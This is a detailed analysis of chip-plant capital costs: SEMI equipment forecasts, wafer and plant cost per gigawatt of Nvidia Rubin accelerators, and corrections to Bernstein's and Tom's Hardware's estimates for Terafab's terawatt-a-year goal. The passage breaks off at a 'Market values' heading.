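The trade association SEMI publishes two forecasts of equipment spending that are easy to confuse. One covers tools for processing 300 mm wafers, the size used for nearly all AI chips. SEMI raised this forecast twice in a year, as the table shows. The first row comes from SEMI (2025), the second from SEMI (2026), and the third from SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook* (2026) and Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026).

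| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $116 billion | $120 billion | $138 billion | – |
| April 2026 | $133 billion | $151 billion | $155 billion | $172 billion |
| October 2026 | $149 billion | $173 billion | $194 billion | $227 billion |

The forecast for 2028 rose by 40% in a year. SEMI expects spending to fall by 6% in 2030 and grow by 9% in 2031, but the recent revisions suggest that forecasts so far ahead deserve little weight.

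SEMI's other forecast covers all chipmaking equipment, including tools for testing, packaging and smaller wafers. In the latest version, from December 8, 2026, SEMI expects sales of $182 billion in 2026, $240 billion in 2027 and $279 billion in 2028 (EconoTimes' *AI Investment Drives SEMI's Semiconductor Equipment Sales Forecast to $279 Billion* (2026)). In July it had expected $229 billion in 2028.

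China Money Network's *China Leads Growth Surge in Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales* (2026) reports the July forecast's breakdown for 2026. Wafer fab equipment accounted for $143.9 billion of the $165.9 billion total, test equipment for $15.3 billion and packaging equipment for $6.7 billion. If wafer fab equipment keeps its 87% share, the December forecast implies about $208 billion for it in 2027. In October, the toolmaker KLA similarly forecast more than $200 billion, according to Chen (2026), in *KLA*.

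Neither forecast includes buildings. SEMI expects construction of 300 mm fabs to cost $47.5 billion in 2026, $63.3 billion in 2027 and $68.4 billion in 2028. Adding construction to the 300 mm equipment forecast gives a total of about $197 billion in 2026 and $262 billion in 2028. Buildings make up 24% to 27% of the total each year, which supports the earlier estimate of 20% to 30% for a single fab.

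These world totals already include most of the chipmakers' capital spending, because a scanner that TSMC buys is also a sale for ASML. Adding TSMC's budget to SEMI's forecast would count the scanner twice. Most of a year's world spending pays for tools in fabs that companies began earlier, including many for older kinds of chip. Dividing that spending by the 20 fabs and production lines on which SEMI expects construction to begin in 2026 would therefore give a misleading figure of about $10 billion each.

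Chipmakers' spending plans can exceed SEMI's forecasts. In June SEMI (2026) forecast $57 billion of spending on 300 mm memory equipment worldwide in 2027, which is probably too low. Micron has since said it will spend more than $50 billion in its 2027 financial year. Even if half of that goes on buildings, Micron's equipment spending would equal almost half of the forecast, although Micron is the smallest of the three main DRAM makers.

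SEMI's regional forecast provides a rough check on the American programmes. It expects spending on 300 mm equipment in the Americas to rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029. Steady growth between those years would bring the four-year total to about $113 billion. If tools make up 60% to 75% of the $221 billion that TSMC has left to spend in Arizona, they will cost $133 billion to $166 billion. That is more than SEMI expects all chipmakers to spend on equipment in the Americas by the end of 2029, even before counting tools for Terafab, Micron, Intel or Samsung. Unless SEMI's forecast is much too low, TSMC will still be equipping its Arizona fabs in the 2030s.

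## Converting a gigawatt of AI chips into wafers and plant cost

Building enough plants to make a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips every year would cost about $8 billion at the central rates from the earlier sections, with more than half of that spent on memory plants. The estimate uses Dylan Patel's wafer counts from March 2026. A separate estimate, based on the number of chips in a Rubin rack, agrees with Patel's count for memory but gives only about half as many logic wafers.

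### From power to plants

The first step is to work out how many accelerators a gigawatt can power. The estimator then converts accelerators into dies, dies into wafers a year, and wafers a year into monthly capacity. Multiplying each kind of capacity by its capital cost and adding the results gives the total:

capital cost = (data-centre power × share that reaches the racks ÷ power per accelerator) × the sum, over every kind of die, of [dies per accelerator ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × stacking and packaging yield) ÷ 12 × capital cost per wafer of monthly capacity]

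For a packaging plant, packages take the place of dies, and packaging yield is the only yield.

The power per accelerator has to include a share of the power used by everything else in the rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, described in *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), holds 72 Rubin accelerators, 36 Vera processors and 36 switch chips that connect the accelerators. The rack draws 180 to 220 kilowatts, or 2.5 to 3.1 kilowatts per accelerator.

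Each accelerator draws 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on which of Nvidia's two standard power settings the owner chooses. At the higher setting, a board with two accelerators and one Vera CPU draws about 4.8 kilowatts, so the rack's 36 boards draw about 173 kilowatts. That leaves about 47 kilowatts of the rack's power for the switches, network cards and other parts.

Both power settings use the same hardware, and the owner switches between them in software. Chu and colleagues report that several large buyers run their accelerators at lower power to get more computing from each watt. A gigawatt can supply 400,000 accelerators in racks that draw 180 kilowatts, but only 327,000 in racks that draw 220 kilowatts. The examples below assume 200 kilowatts per rack, which gives 360,000 accelerators per gigawatt.

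Each Rubin accelerator has two processor dies, both about as large as a scanner can print. If a wafer holds 60 such dies, 70% of them work and 98% survive packaging, the calculation for these dies is:

360,000 × 2 ÷ (60 × 0.70 × 0.98) = about 17,500 wafers a year

That is about 1,460 WSPM. A new 3 nm plant costs roughly $0.6 billion per 1,000 WSPM, so the capacity for these dies would cost about $0.9 billion.

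The share of power that reaches the racks depends on where the estimator measures the gigawatt. According to *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a report from the Japanese bank MUFG, computing equipment has historically used about 60% of a data centre's power. The share should be higher in a new AI data centre, because liquid cooling needs less energy than air cooling. But some of the electricity for computing equipment goes to network equipment outside the accelerator racks. The savings that Chu and colleagues calculate for one type of Rubin cluster imply that networking uses roughly a tenth of the cluster's power.

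Patel gives the figures as wafers for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, but seems to assume that nearly all the power reaches the racks. Chiam and colleagues estimate that about 109,000 wafers at 3 nm would make 0.7 million Rubin accelerators. At that rate, Patel's 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000, close to the number that fills a gigawatt of racks. The match helps explain what Patel means by a gigawatt, but it isn't independent evidence for the wafer count, because Chiam and colleagues work at Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. The examples here therefore measure the gigawatt at the racks. If only 80% of a data centre's power reached them, each gigawatt at the grid connection would need 80% of the wafers and plant.

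### The cost at published and central rates

By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of AI chips takes 55,000 wafers of 3 nm, 6,000 of 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Making a gigawatt of chips every year would therefore require capacity of about 5,100 wafer starts per month (WSPM) for logic and 14,200 WSPM for DRAM.

At published plant prices, this capacity would cost between about $5 billion and $17.5 billion, excluding packaging. The low figure uses IBS's price for logic and the Tom's Hardware minimum for DRAM. The high figure prices logic at the middle of the Tom's Hardware range for a 2 nm phase, and DRAM at the single rate Bernstein gives for logic and memory fabs. DRAM makes up $9.9 billion of the high figure, compared with $3.5 billion at the central DRAM rate.

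The next table uses the central rates and adds packaging. It assumes 15 packages per wafer for Rubin, as for the B300, because both have two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The 5 nm rate is the central 2 nm estimate, reduced in line with Bajarin's prices for the two generations.

| Kind of capacity | Wafers a year | Wafers a month | Cost per 1,000 wafers a month | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
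| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 4,600 | $0.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 500 | $0.44 billion | $0.2 billion |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 14,200 | $0.25 billion | $3.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | 24,500 | 2,000 | $0.14 billion | $0.3 billion |
| HBM stacking | 100,000 | 8,300 | $0.14 billion | $1.2 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **$8.0 billion** |

The stacking row is the least certain because it relies on the packaging section's crude assumption that the CoWoS rate applies to the DRAM wafers that go into HBM. Without stacking, the total would be $6.8 billion.

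Using the low estimate for every kind of plant reduces the total to $4.7 billion, and using the high estimate for each raises it to $13.6 billion.

The plants are cheap compared with the data centres that use their chips. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, including the chips, costs roughly $50 billion. Plants that cost $8 billion and ran at full output for five years would supply chips for five gigawatts. That would be $1.6 billion per gigawatt, or about 3% of the data centre's cost.

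### Checking the wafer counts

Patel does not show the calculation behind the wafer counts, but they can be checked directly against the contents of a Rubin rack. The table below counts the main chips in a gigawatt of racks, using the yields from the earlier examples. It assumes that the Vera and switch dies are as large as Rubin's. Chu and colleagues say this is true of Vera's main die, but it is a guess for the switch.

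| Contents of a gigawatt of Rubin racks | Quantity | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin processor dies | 720,000 | 17,500 |
| Vera processor dies | 180,000 | 4,400 |
| Switch dies | 180,000 | 4,400 |
| HBM stacks | 2.9 million | 100,000 |
| Ordinary DRAM for Vera | 184–276 million gigabytes | 58,000–86,000 |

The two memory rows add up to between 158,000 and 186,000 wafers. Patel's 170,000 is close to the middle of that range, which suggests that the figure includes Vera's ordinary memory as well as the HBM. The last row is a range because buyers can choose between 1,024 and 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory for each Vera.

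Patel's DRAM figure could still be too low, because Rubin uses HBM4. If HBM4 takes four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, rather than the three times assumed in the table, HBM alone would take about 132,000 wafers and the total would be 190,000 to 219,000.

The logic rows add up to about 26,000 wafers, less than half of Patel's 55,000 at 3 nm. Bernstein's estimate is close to this lower count. Tom's Hardware reports Bernstein's wafer requirements for a terawatt of chips a year, which work out to 22,400 wafers of accelerator dies and 2,700 of processor dies per gigawatt. Bernstein used Rubin Ultra, a later version of the chip, so its figure isn't an exact test of Patel's.

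Epoch AI's estimates provide another check, on the accelerator dies alone. They imply that the four largest designers of AI chips used roughly 400,000 advanced logic wafers and 550,000 CoWoS packaging wafers for the chips they made in 2025, or about 1.4 packaging wafers per logic wafer. The direct count for Rubin gives the same ratio, with 24,500 packaging wafers and 17,500 logic wafers.

This is mainly a consistency check, because Epoch AI models the designers' wafer use from assumed die sizes and yields, and the direct count also uses the formulas in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. But the ratio makes it very unlikely that accelerator dies account for most of Patel's 55,000 wafers.

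Lower yields and smaller chips could explain the difference. If only half of the large dies worked, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range, making them would take about 37,000 wafers, leaving 18,000 for everything the direct count omits. Chiam and colleagues list several other 3 nm chips, including network switches outside the rack and signal processors for optical cables. Rubin and Vera also have smaller dies that handle connections to other chips. Together, these chips and dies could plausibly take several thousand wafers, but 18,000 seems high.

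Patel's logic figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate, which may reflect poor yields early in Rubin's production. Using 26,000 wafers instead would reduce the cost of plants that can make a gigawatt of chips a year from $8.0 billion to $6.5 billion. The total falls by less than a fifth because memory makes up so much of it.

The direct count includes the Vera processors, switches and ordinary DRAM, which the earlier examples for a million accelerators left out. Those examples covered only the accelerator dies, HBM and CoWoS packages. At central rates, the plants for 360,000 accelerators alone would cost about $4.4 billion, including HBM stacking. The other chips in the rack therefore add $2 billion to $4 billion.

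The conversion changes with each generation of chip. Racks of Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, hold 72 accelerators with two large dies each, as Rubin racks do, but draw only 120 to 140 kilowatts. At 130 kilowatts a rack, a gigawatt can power about 554,000 Blackwell accelerators, 54% more than with Rubin. With the same number of dies per wafer and the same yields, their dies would also take 54% more wafers.

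A gigawatt of Rubin also does more computing, at least for some kinds of work. Chu and colleagues put one Rubin accelerator at 3.5 times the speed of the Blackwell version in Nvidia's GB200 rack for 4-bit arithmetic and 1.6 times for 16-bit. A gigawatt powers fewer Rubin accelerators, so a gigawatt of Rubin does about 2.3 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as a gigawatt of GB200 racks, but almost the same amount of 16-bit.

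### Which inputs matter most

The table below shows how the $8.0 billion estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. It orders the inputs by the size of their effect.

| Input | Range | Capital cost of a gigawatt a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logic plant cost per 1,000 WSPM, at 3 nm | $0.36–1.07 billion | $6.8–10.3 billion |
| DRAM plant cost per 1,000 WSPM | $0.15–0.4 billion | $6.6–10.1 billion |
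| Share of data-centre power that reaches the racks | 60–100% | $4.8–8.0 billion |
| Packaging and stacking plant cost per 1,000 wafers a month | $0.08–0.25 billion | $7.3–9.1 billion |
| Power per rack | 180–220 kilowatts | $7.2–8.9 billion |
| 3 nm wafers per gigawatt | 26,000–55,000 | $6.5–8.0 billion |
| Wafers per gigabyte of HBM, relative to ordinary DRAM | 3–4 times | $8.0–8.6 billion |
| Ordinary DRAM per Vera processor | 1,024–1,536 gigabytes | $7.7–8.3 billion |
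| Packages per CoWoS wafer | 10–20 | $7.9–8.1 billion |

The uncertainties in logic and DRAM plant costs have almost the same effect on the total. The range of possible costs is wider for logic, but a gigawatt needs almost three times as much DRAM capacity. Better evidence on the cost of DRAM fabs would therefore improve the estimate, as it would for logic fabs, which get more attention.

The share of power that reaches the racks has a large effect on the estimate mainly because its range starts as low as 60%. That figure describes older data centres, and 80% to 90% is more realistic for a new AI data centre. The estimator can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating whether the gigawatt is measured at the racks or at the grid connection.

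The number of packages per wafer has little effect on the total cost because CoWoS capacity is so cheap, but it determines how many accelerators a packaging plant can finish.

Several inputs may change together. A newcomer in the United States would probably pay the high rate for all three kinds of plant. Its yields would also be lower at first, so it would need more wafers per gigawatt. If the high rates brought the total to $13.6 billion and lower yields raised the number of wafers by a fifth, the plants to make a gigawatt of chips a year would cost about $16 billion.

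### Common mistakes

Unit errors can change the result more than any of the uncertainties above. The next table shows how each error alone would change the $8.0 billion estimate.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading yearly wafers as monthly | $96 billion |
| Counting each processor die as a complete accelerator | $16 billion |
| Pricing DRAM at the 2 nm logic rate | $15.8 billion |
| Dividing by the accelerator's own power instead of its share of the rack's | $10.6–11.1 billion |
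| Applying yield twice | about $9.6 billion |
| Pricing 3 nm wafers at the 2 nm rate | $8.9 billion |

Confusing yearly and monthly wafers is the most serious mistake because it changes the result by a factor of twelve. In the AI-generated article *Terafab's 1GW AI Compute Goal Requires Massive Fab Capacity*, Smith puts the requirement for one gigawatt at about 50,000 wafer starts per month (WSPM) of logic and 140,000 WSPM of DRAM, and concludes that a gigawatt would need the full output of two to four major fabs. Both numbers are close to Patel's totals, so they are almost certainly the total wafers needed for a gigawatt, not monthly rates. Making those 190,000 wafers over a year would take only about 16,000 WSPM.

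The same confusion can make a requirement look too small. Tom's Hardware reports that Bernstein estimates a terawatt would need 25.1 million logic wafers and 15.8 million HBM wafers, and describes both figures as yearly. But Bernstein's upper estimate is 358 fabs with 50,000 WSPM each, or 17.9 million wafers a month. The wafer figures add up to that total only if the logic figure is yearly, or 2.1 million a month, and the HBM figure is already monthly.

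Longport's summary supports reading Bernstein's HBM figure as monthly, since it gives Bernstein's range as 7 million to 18 million wafer starts a month and describes HBM as the dominant part. On that reading, Bernstein's estimate comes to about 190,000 HBM wafers per gigawatt, similar to Patel's figure for DRAM. If the figure were yearly, a gigawatt would need only 16,000, far too few for the memory in the racks.

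It is easy to mistake dies for accelerators because Nvidia once counted them that way. According to Chu and colleagues, the company originally called the Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 processor dies, and renamed it NVL72 shortly before January 2026. Anyone who takes 144 accelerators from an older document and assigns each one two dies and eight HBM stacks will calculate twice the correct number of wafers.

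Dividing a gigawatt by an accelerator's own power, 1.8 kilowatts, gives 556,000 accelerators, but this leaves out the power used by the rest of the rack. Each accelerator's share of a 180-kilowatt rack is 2.5 kilowatts, which lowers the number to 400,000. If only 60% of a data centre's power reached the racks, the number would fall to 240,000, less than half the first estimate. The accelerator's own power is the right divisor if a company promises chips that themselves draw a gigawatt, but the data centres for those chips will need considerably more than a gigawatt.

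Wafer counts such as Patel's are the number of wafers a fab has to process, so they should already allow for dies that fail. The $9.6 billion in the table comes from dividing the logic wafers by a yield of 80% and the HBM wafers by 70%, as if Patel had ignored yield. Tom's Hardware made this mistake with Bernstein's logic and HBM wafers, and raised its count of logic fabs from 105 to 126 to allow for an 80% yield. It also miscalculated the adjustment, because 105 divided by 0.8 is 131.

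Pricing 3 nm wafers at the 2 nm rate adds only about $0.9 billion, but as AI chips move to 2 nm, the opposite error of pricing 2 nm wafers at the 3 nm rate will become more likely. Estimates for 2 nm chips will need a new wafer count as well as the higher plant price, because a 2 nm wafer holds more transistors than a 3 nm one. The extra transistors may not make up for the higher price. Bajarin finds that the cost per transistor, roughly flat for several generations, is now rising at 2 nm.

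## Checking the published estimates for a terawatt a year

At the central rates, plants that can make a terawatt of AI chips a year would cost about $8 trillion, a thousand times the cost for a gigawatt. Two much better-known estimates were published in March 2026. The brokerage Bernstein put the cost at $5 trillion to $13 trillion, and Tom's Hardware put it at "well north of $4 trillion". Both have the right order of magnitude, but each contains a large error. Bernstein priced memory fabs as if they were logic fabs. Tom's Hardware seems to have mistaken a monthly count of memory wafers for a yearly one, and so left more than 90% of the memory fabs out of its total.

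### Bernstein's estimate

The target comes from Elon Musk, who announced Terafab in March 2026 as a project that would one day support a terawatt of computing power a year (Fortune, 2026). In August, SpaceX and Tesla still expected their combined demand to pass a terawatt eventually, according to Fortune. Wallstreetcn's *Bernstein "Pours Cold Water"* (2026) puts current world supply at around 20 gigawatts a year, so the target is about 50 times as much. Terafab's $16.8 billion first stage is less than 1% of any of the totals discussed here.

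Bernstein's analysts, led by Stacy Rasgon, started with the power of an Nvidia rack and worked out how many racks a terawatt would supply. They counted the GPUs (Nvidia's term for its accelerators), CPUs and HBM in those racks, and converted the chips into wafers using assumed die sizes and yields. The result was 7 million to 18 million wafer starts per month (WSPM). They then assumed that every fab has a capacity of 50,000 WSPM and costs $35 billion:

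7.1 million WSPM ÷ 50,000 = 142 fabs, which cost $5.0 trillion

17.9 million WSPM ÷ 50,000 = 358 fabs, which cost $12.5 trillion

Rounding gives the published ranges of 140 to 360 fabs and $5 trillion to $13 trillion. Both ranges come entirely from uncertainty about the number of wafers, since Bernstein used one price and one fab size.

Bernstein called the calculation very rough and left out networking, optical, analog and power chips. It put the world's total capacity at about 16 million WSPM, after converting smaller wafers to their 300 mm equivalent. Only about 5 million of that is memory or logic at 4 nm and below, so the high estimate is about three and a half times the existing capacity for those chips.

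### The recalculation by Tom's Hardware

Tom's Hardware published the wafer counts behind Bernstein's high estimate: 22.4 million for GPUs, 2.716 million for CPUs and 15.824 million for HBM. It described all three as yearly. It recalculated the number of fabs using its own figures of about $30 billion for a logic fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and at least $20 billion for a DRAM fab that starts 150,000 a month.

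| Plants | Yield allowance | Number of fabs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | none | 105 | $3.15 trillion |
| Logic | 80% | 126 | $3.78 trillion |
| DRAM | none | 9 | $0.18 trillion |
| DRAM | 70% | at least 12 | $0.24 trillion |
| Packaging | – | tens or hundreds | hundreds of billions |

Including yield allowances, the fabs would cost $4.02 trillion, and packaging brings the total to "well north of $4 trillion". Land and the development of manufacturing processes would cost extra.

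A shorter article, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*, presents this total as broadly in line with Bernstein's. It says Terafab would need up to 358 fabs worth $5 trillion, but $5 trillion is Bernstein's price for 142 fabs. At $35 billion each, 358 fabs cost $12.5 trillion.

Tom's Hardware started from the wafers in Bernstein's high estimate and reached a total near Bernstein's low one, so pairing its total with the low estimate made the recalculation look more reliable than it was. Compared with the high estimate of $12.5 trillion, the total was too low by a factor of about three. Different assumptions about logic fabs could not explain the gap, because they raised the cost.

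### Monthly or yearly wafers

As the previous section explained, Bernstein's estimate of 358 fabs is consistent with its wafer counts only if the logic figures are yearly and the HBM figure is monthly. The table shows how far off the other combinations are.

| Logic wafers | HBM wafers | Total WSPM | Number of fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| yearly | yearly | 3.4 million | 68 |
| yearly | monthly | 17.9 million | 358 |
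| monthly | yearly | 26.4 million | 529 |
| monthly | monthly | 40.9 million | 819 |

If all the figures were yearly, as Tom's Hardware assumed, a terawatt would need less than the 5 million wafer starts per month of capacity that Bernstein said already exists for memory and advanced logic.

The logic figures also make it possible to work out which racks Bernstein had in mind. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra rack is supposed to draw 600 kilowatts and is called NVL576, after its 576 GPU dies. A terawatt would supply 1.67 million of these racks, with 960 million GPU dies. Bernstein assumed dies of about 825 square millimetres, and the area of a 300 mm wafer is equal to 85.7 of them. If half of the dies work:

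960 million ÷ (85.7 × 0.5) = 22.4 million wafers a year

That matches the published figure exactly. The same method gives 2.716 million CPU wafers if each rack has 72 CPUs, each 800 square millimetres. Bernstein almost certainly used these assumptions, and its logic figures must be yearly.

The HBM figure cannot be a yearly total under the same assumptions. With four GPU dies in each package, a terawatt of racks would contain 240 million packages. Even if each package had only eight HBM stacks of 12 dies, the racks would need 23 billion DRAM dies. Making that many from 15.8 million wafers would require more than 1,450 working dies per wafer, but fewer than 600 dies measuring 11 mm by 11 mm fit on a wafer.

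If the estimate is monthly, it comes to 190 million HBM wafers a year. If each package had 16 stacks of 16 dies, every wafer would have to supply about 324 good dies. That is 55% of the dies that fit on a wafer, a reasonable share after losses at the wafer's edge, in testing and in stacking.

Besides Patel's DRAM count, two other sources support the monthly reading. firesidealpha's *Battle for the AI Data Center* reports Rasgon's view that HBM probably makes up 85% or more of the silicon area in an AI chip package. HBM accounts for 88% of Bernstein's wafers if the figure is monthly, but only 39% if it is yearly.

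*Terafab: One Terawatt of Compute Per Year* (2026), an essay by a former engineer at ASML, gives a separate count based on Nvidia's GB200 racks. A terawatt of those racks would hold 600 million accelerators and need 4.8 billion HBM stacks. At the yields in the earlier DRAM example, stacks of eight dies would take 8.5 million wafers a month, and stacks of 12 would take 13.6 million. The essay's logic count is 25 million to 30 million wafers a year, also close to Bernstein's.

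All this is still an inference. Bernstein's original table would confirm or refute it, but neither Tom's Hardware nor Wallstreetcn reproduces the table. They also don't give the wafer counts behind Bernstein's low estimate, so that estimate can't be checked the same way.

### Yield counted twice

Bernstein's logic count matches a 50% yield, which confirms that the count already includes failed dies. Tom's Hardware therefore counted yield twice when it added its own allowances. Its allowance for logic added $0.63 trillion to its total.

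Bernstein's 50% looks low for yield because it also has to cover the partial dies at the edge of each wafer. The former ASML engineer estimates that 69 whole dies of around 800 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so Bernstein's figure of about 43 good dies would mean that 62% of the whole dies work. The 43 is also almost the same as the 42 good dies per wafer in the earlier Rubin example. There is no reason to add a further allowance for a normal new plant, although a newcomer might do worse in its first years.

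### The corrected total

Correcting the HBM figure greatly raises the total cost of the memory fabs. Making 15.8 million wafers a month would take about 105 DRAM fabs with a capacity of 150,000 wafers a month each, which would cost $2.1 trillion at the prices Tom's Hardware used. The number of logic fabs happens to be the same. Without the second yield allowance, the logic and DRAM fabs together would cost $5.3 trillion before packaging.

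The two mistakes in the original calculation partly cancelled out. Reading the HBM count as yearly removed $1.9 trillion from the total, and counting yield twice added about $0.7 trillion.

Bernstein's high estimate overstates the cost of memory because it prices HBM fabs as if they were logic fabs. About 316 of its 358 fabs are for HBM, and they account for $11.1 trillion of the $12.5 trillion total. At the central DRAM rate of $0.25 billion per 1,000 WSPM, the same capacity would cost $4.0 trillion. The $7.1 trillion difference is more than half of the estimate.

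Bernstein's assumptions imply 42 logic fabs costing $1.5 trillion, less than half of the $3.15 trillion from Tom's Hardware, because Bernstein assumes much more capacity per fab. TSMC's spending fits Bernstein's figure better, as the section on logic fabs showed.

The next table prices the wafers in Bernstein's high estimate at the low, central and high rates for each kind of plant. It uses 3 nm rates for logic because TrendForce reports that Nvidia will make Rubin Ultra on a version of TSMC's 3 nm process. The packaging figures assume seven packages per wafer, since four GPU dies and 16 HBM stacks need an interposer about 75 mm square.

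| Kind of capacity | Wafers a month | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 2.1 million | $0.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| DRAM for HBM | 15.8 million | $2.4 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
| CoWoS packaging | 2.9 million | $0.2 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| HBM stacking | 15.8 million | $1.3 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $4.0 trillion |
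| **Total (before rounding)** | | **$4.6 trillion** | **$7.8 trillion** | **$13.3 trillion** |

The corrected range is almost the same as Bernstein's, but it comes from applying different prices to one wafer count, whereas Bernstein's comes from applying one price to different wafer counts. The corrected range also includes packaging and stacking, which aren't in Bernstein's wafer count. Patel's wafer counts give nearly the same totals of $4.7 trillion, $8.0 trillion and $13.6 trillion.

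Leaving out HBM stacking, again the least certain row, would reduce the central total to $5.6 trillion, which is close to the corrected figure based on Tom's Hardware's prices. Moving the logic to 2 nm would add $0.4 trillion if the number of wafers stayed the same.

Bernstein's count also omits the ordinary DRAM that CPUs use. If each of the 120 million CPUs had as much memory as Nvidia's Vera, making that memory would require another 3.2 million to 4.8 million WSPM of DRAM capacity, which would cost $0.8 trillion to $1.2 trillion. TechInsights (2026) describes memory as the main open question about Terafab and considers flash storage as well as HBM and DRAM.

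Memory, including stacking, makes up almost 80% of the corrected central total, even without ordinary DRAM. In the Tom's Hardware calculation, DRAM fabs were only about 6% of total fab cost, which would imply that a terawatt depends mostly on building logic fabs. Logic production would still have to grow enormously, because 25.1 million wafers a year is seven to eight times Epoch AI's estimate of recent world supply at advanced generations, 3.2 million to 3.5 million a year.

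The wafer prices behind the central estimate are similar to those that the bank UBS seems to have used for Terafab. 赵 reports in *未来5年砸出今年全年市场规模* that UBS thinks the project's initial $55 billion could pay for 80,000 WSPM of memory and two logic fabs of 20,000 WSPM each, plus a mask shop and packaging. The memory and 2 nm logic would cost $52 billion at the central rates and $92 billion at the high rates. UBS worked backwards from the budget to the capacity, so its figures are evidence of what its analysts consider a normal price, not of what Terafab will pay.

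The former ASML engineer thinks Terafab could realistically reach 50 to 100 gigawatts a year within a decade, at a cost of "several trillion". At the central rate, the chip plants for that capacity would cost $0.4 trillion to $0.8 trillion. Several trillion would make sense if it included data centres, which the essay prices at $59 billion per gigawatt, including their chips and power plants.

### If future chips need less silicon per watt

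SpaceX expects a million wafers a month to support a terawatt of computing, according to Wallstreetcn's *SpaceX展望Terafab*. That is 12,000 wafers a year for each gigawatt, far fewer than the 215,000 in Bernstein's high estimate. Musk had given the same ultimate capacity in March, starting from 100,000 wafers a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* cites Korean press reports that Terafab has informally told equipment makers that about 700,000 of the wafers would be for memory and more than 300,000 for logic. If all the logic wafers were for GPUs and each supplied 43 good dies, each die would have to account for 6.5 kilowatts to reach a terawatt a year. A Rubin Ultra die accounts for about one kilowatt, including its share of the rack. The chips would also have to use less than a twentieth as much memory per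 watt as Rubin Ultra.

Chips draw more power for their size than they used to. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, draws 700 watts with one large die, while each of Rubin's two dies draws 900 to 1,150 watts, an increase of 30% to 65% in four years. Even at the faster rate, power per die would take about 15 years to rise sixfold. SpaceX plans a high-power chip designed for use in orbit, which might speed this up, but it has not published a design that would explain the difference.

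The former ASML engineer argues instead from computing per watt. If chips become ten to 30 times more efficient over the next decade, 30 to 100 gigawatts of them could do as much computing as a terawatt of today's chips. As the essay acknowledges, this changes what the target means, and it is a good reason not to treat a terawatt as a fixed amount of computing. But it doesn't reduce the number of wafers in a terawatt of chips, because more efficient chips do more computing with the same power.

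The amount of memory in each package could make a bigger difference to the cost. The essay's forecast is for Rubin Ultra to have four GPU dies and eight HBM stacks, but TrendForce describes a rumoured four-die design with 16 stacks. Bernstein's wafer count fits the 16-stack design. With eight stacks, the central total would fall by about $3 trillion. TrendForce also reports that chipmakers are still planning for two dies per package. That change would leave the total roughly the same if the number of stacks fell in proportion.

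A design without HBM would save even more. The essay suggests wafer-scale chips, such as those from the American company Cerebras, which turn a whole wafer into one processor and need much less packaging. It estimates that they could cut silicon use by a factor of three to five, but gives no calculation. Bernstein estimates that the GPU dies from one wafer support about 45 kilowatts of racks, so wafer-scale chips would need fewer logic wafers only if each wafer supported more than that. They could still cost less overall by avoiding HBM, but large AI models would then have to fit in whatever other memory the designers could provide, on the processor or elsewhere.

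For a forecast of Terafab itself, the reported capacity is more useful than the terawatt-a-year figure. Plants for 300,000 wafer starts a month of 2 nm logic and 700,000 of DRAM would cost about $0.4 trillion at the central rates or $0.7 trillion at the high ones, excluding packaging. For the chips Bernstein assumes, that would be enough memory for about 44 gigawatts a year and enough logic for about 143. The extra logic would suit Tesla's robots and cars, whose chips need less memory.

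### If a plant for few products costs less

Readers commenting on the shorter Tom's Hardware article objected that Bernstein had priced plants like TSMC's, which serve many customers, while Terafab would make only a couple of designs in huge numbers. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, made a related argument in an interview reported by 张 in *IPO前夜，SpaceX CFO详解“五位一体超级闭环”*. He said that SpaceX and Tesla would commit to taking all of the plant's output, which would remove the risk of too little demand. He also expects savings from asking engineers to justify every step in the manufacturing process.

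A guaranteed customer makes a plant easier to finance and keeps its tools busy, but it doesn't make the tools cheaper. A fab that makes few products could need fewer tools, because it wastes less time changing between designs. The savings would mostly be in logic, since DRAM fabs already make a few products in very large volumes and their prices reflect this. If specialisation reduced the cost of logic capacity by a quarter, the central total would fall by only $0.3 trillion, or 4%.

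Musk has also said that the industry builds its cleanrooms badly. The building makes up 20% to 30% of a fab's cost, so halving the cost of the building would save only 10% to 15% of the total. Wafers still need protection when they leave their sealed carriers, and the former ASML engineer cites an estimate that wafers spend about 70% of their processing time outside the carriers.

Removing process steps could save more because it would mean fewer tools for both logic and memory. If Terafab eliminated a fifth of the tools in every kind of plant, and tools made up 75% of the cost, it would save 15%, or about $1.2 trillion. But Terafab plans to license Intel's 14A process, and changing many of the steps would mean redeveloping and retesting much of it. Bernstein also doubts that combining chip design, logic, memory and packaging in one company would be efficient, because the industry has done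 better with specialised firms.

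## Comparing the total with market values, budgets and yearly spending

Plants that can make a terawatt of AI chips a year would cost about $8 trillion, which is more than any company is worth and more than the US government spends in a year. Journalists made both comparisons in March 2026, using Bernstein's low estimate of $5 trillion. The comparisons give a sense of scale, but they compare a cost paid over many years with a company's market value and a single year of government spending. If building took ten years, $8 trillion would be less than 1% of world output a year. The data centres for a terawatt of chips would be much harder to afford, at more than $50 trillion every year.

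### Market values

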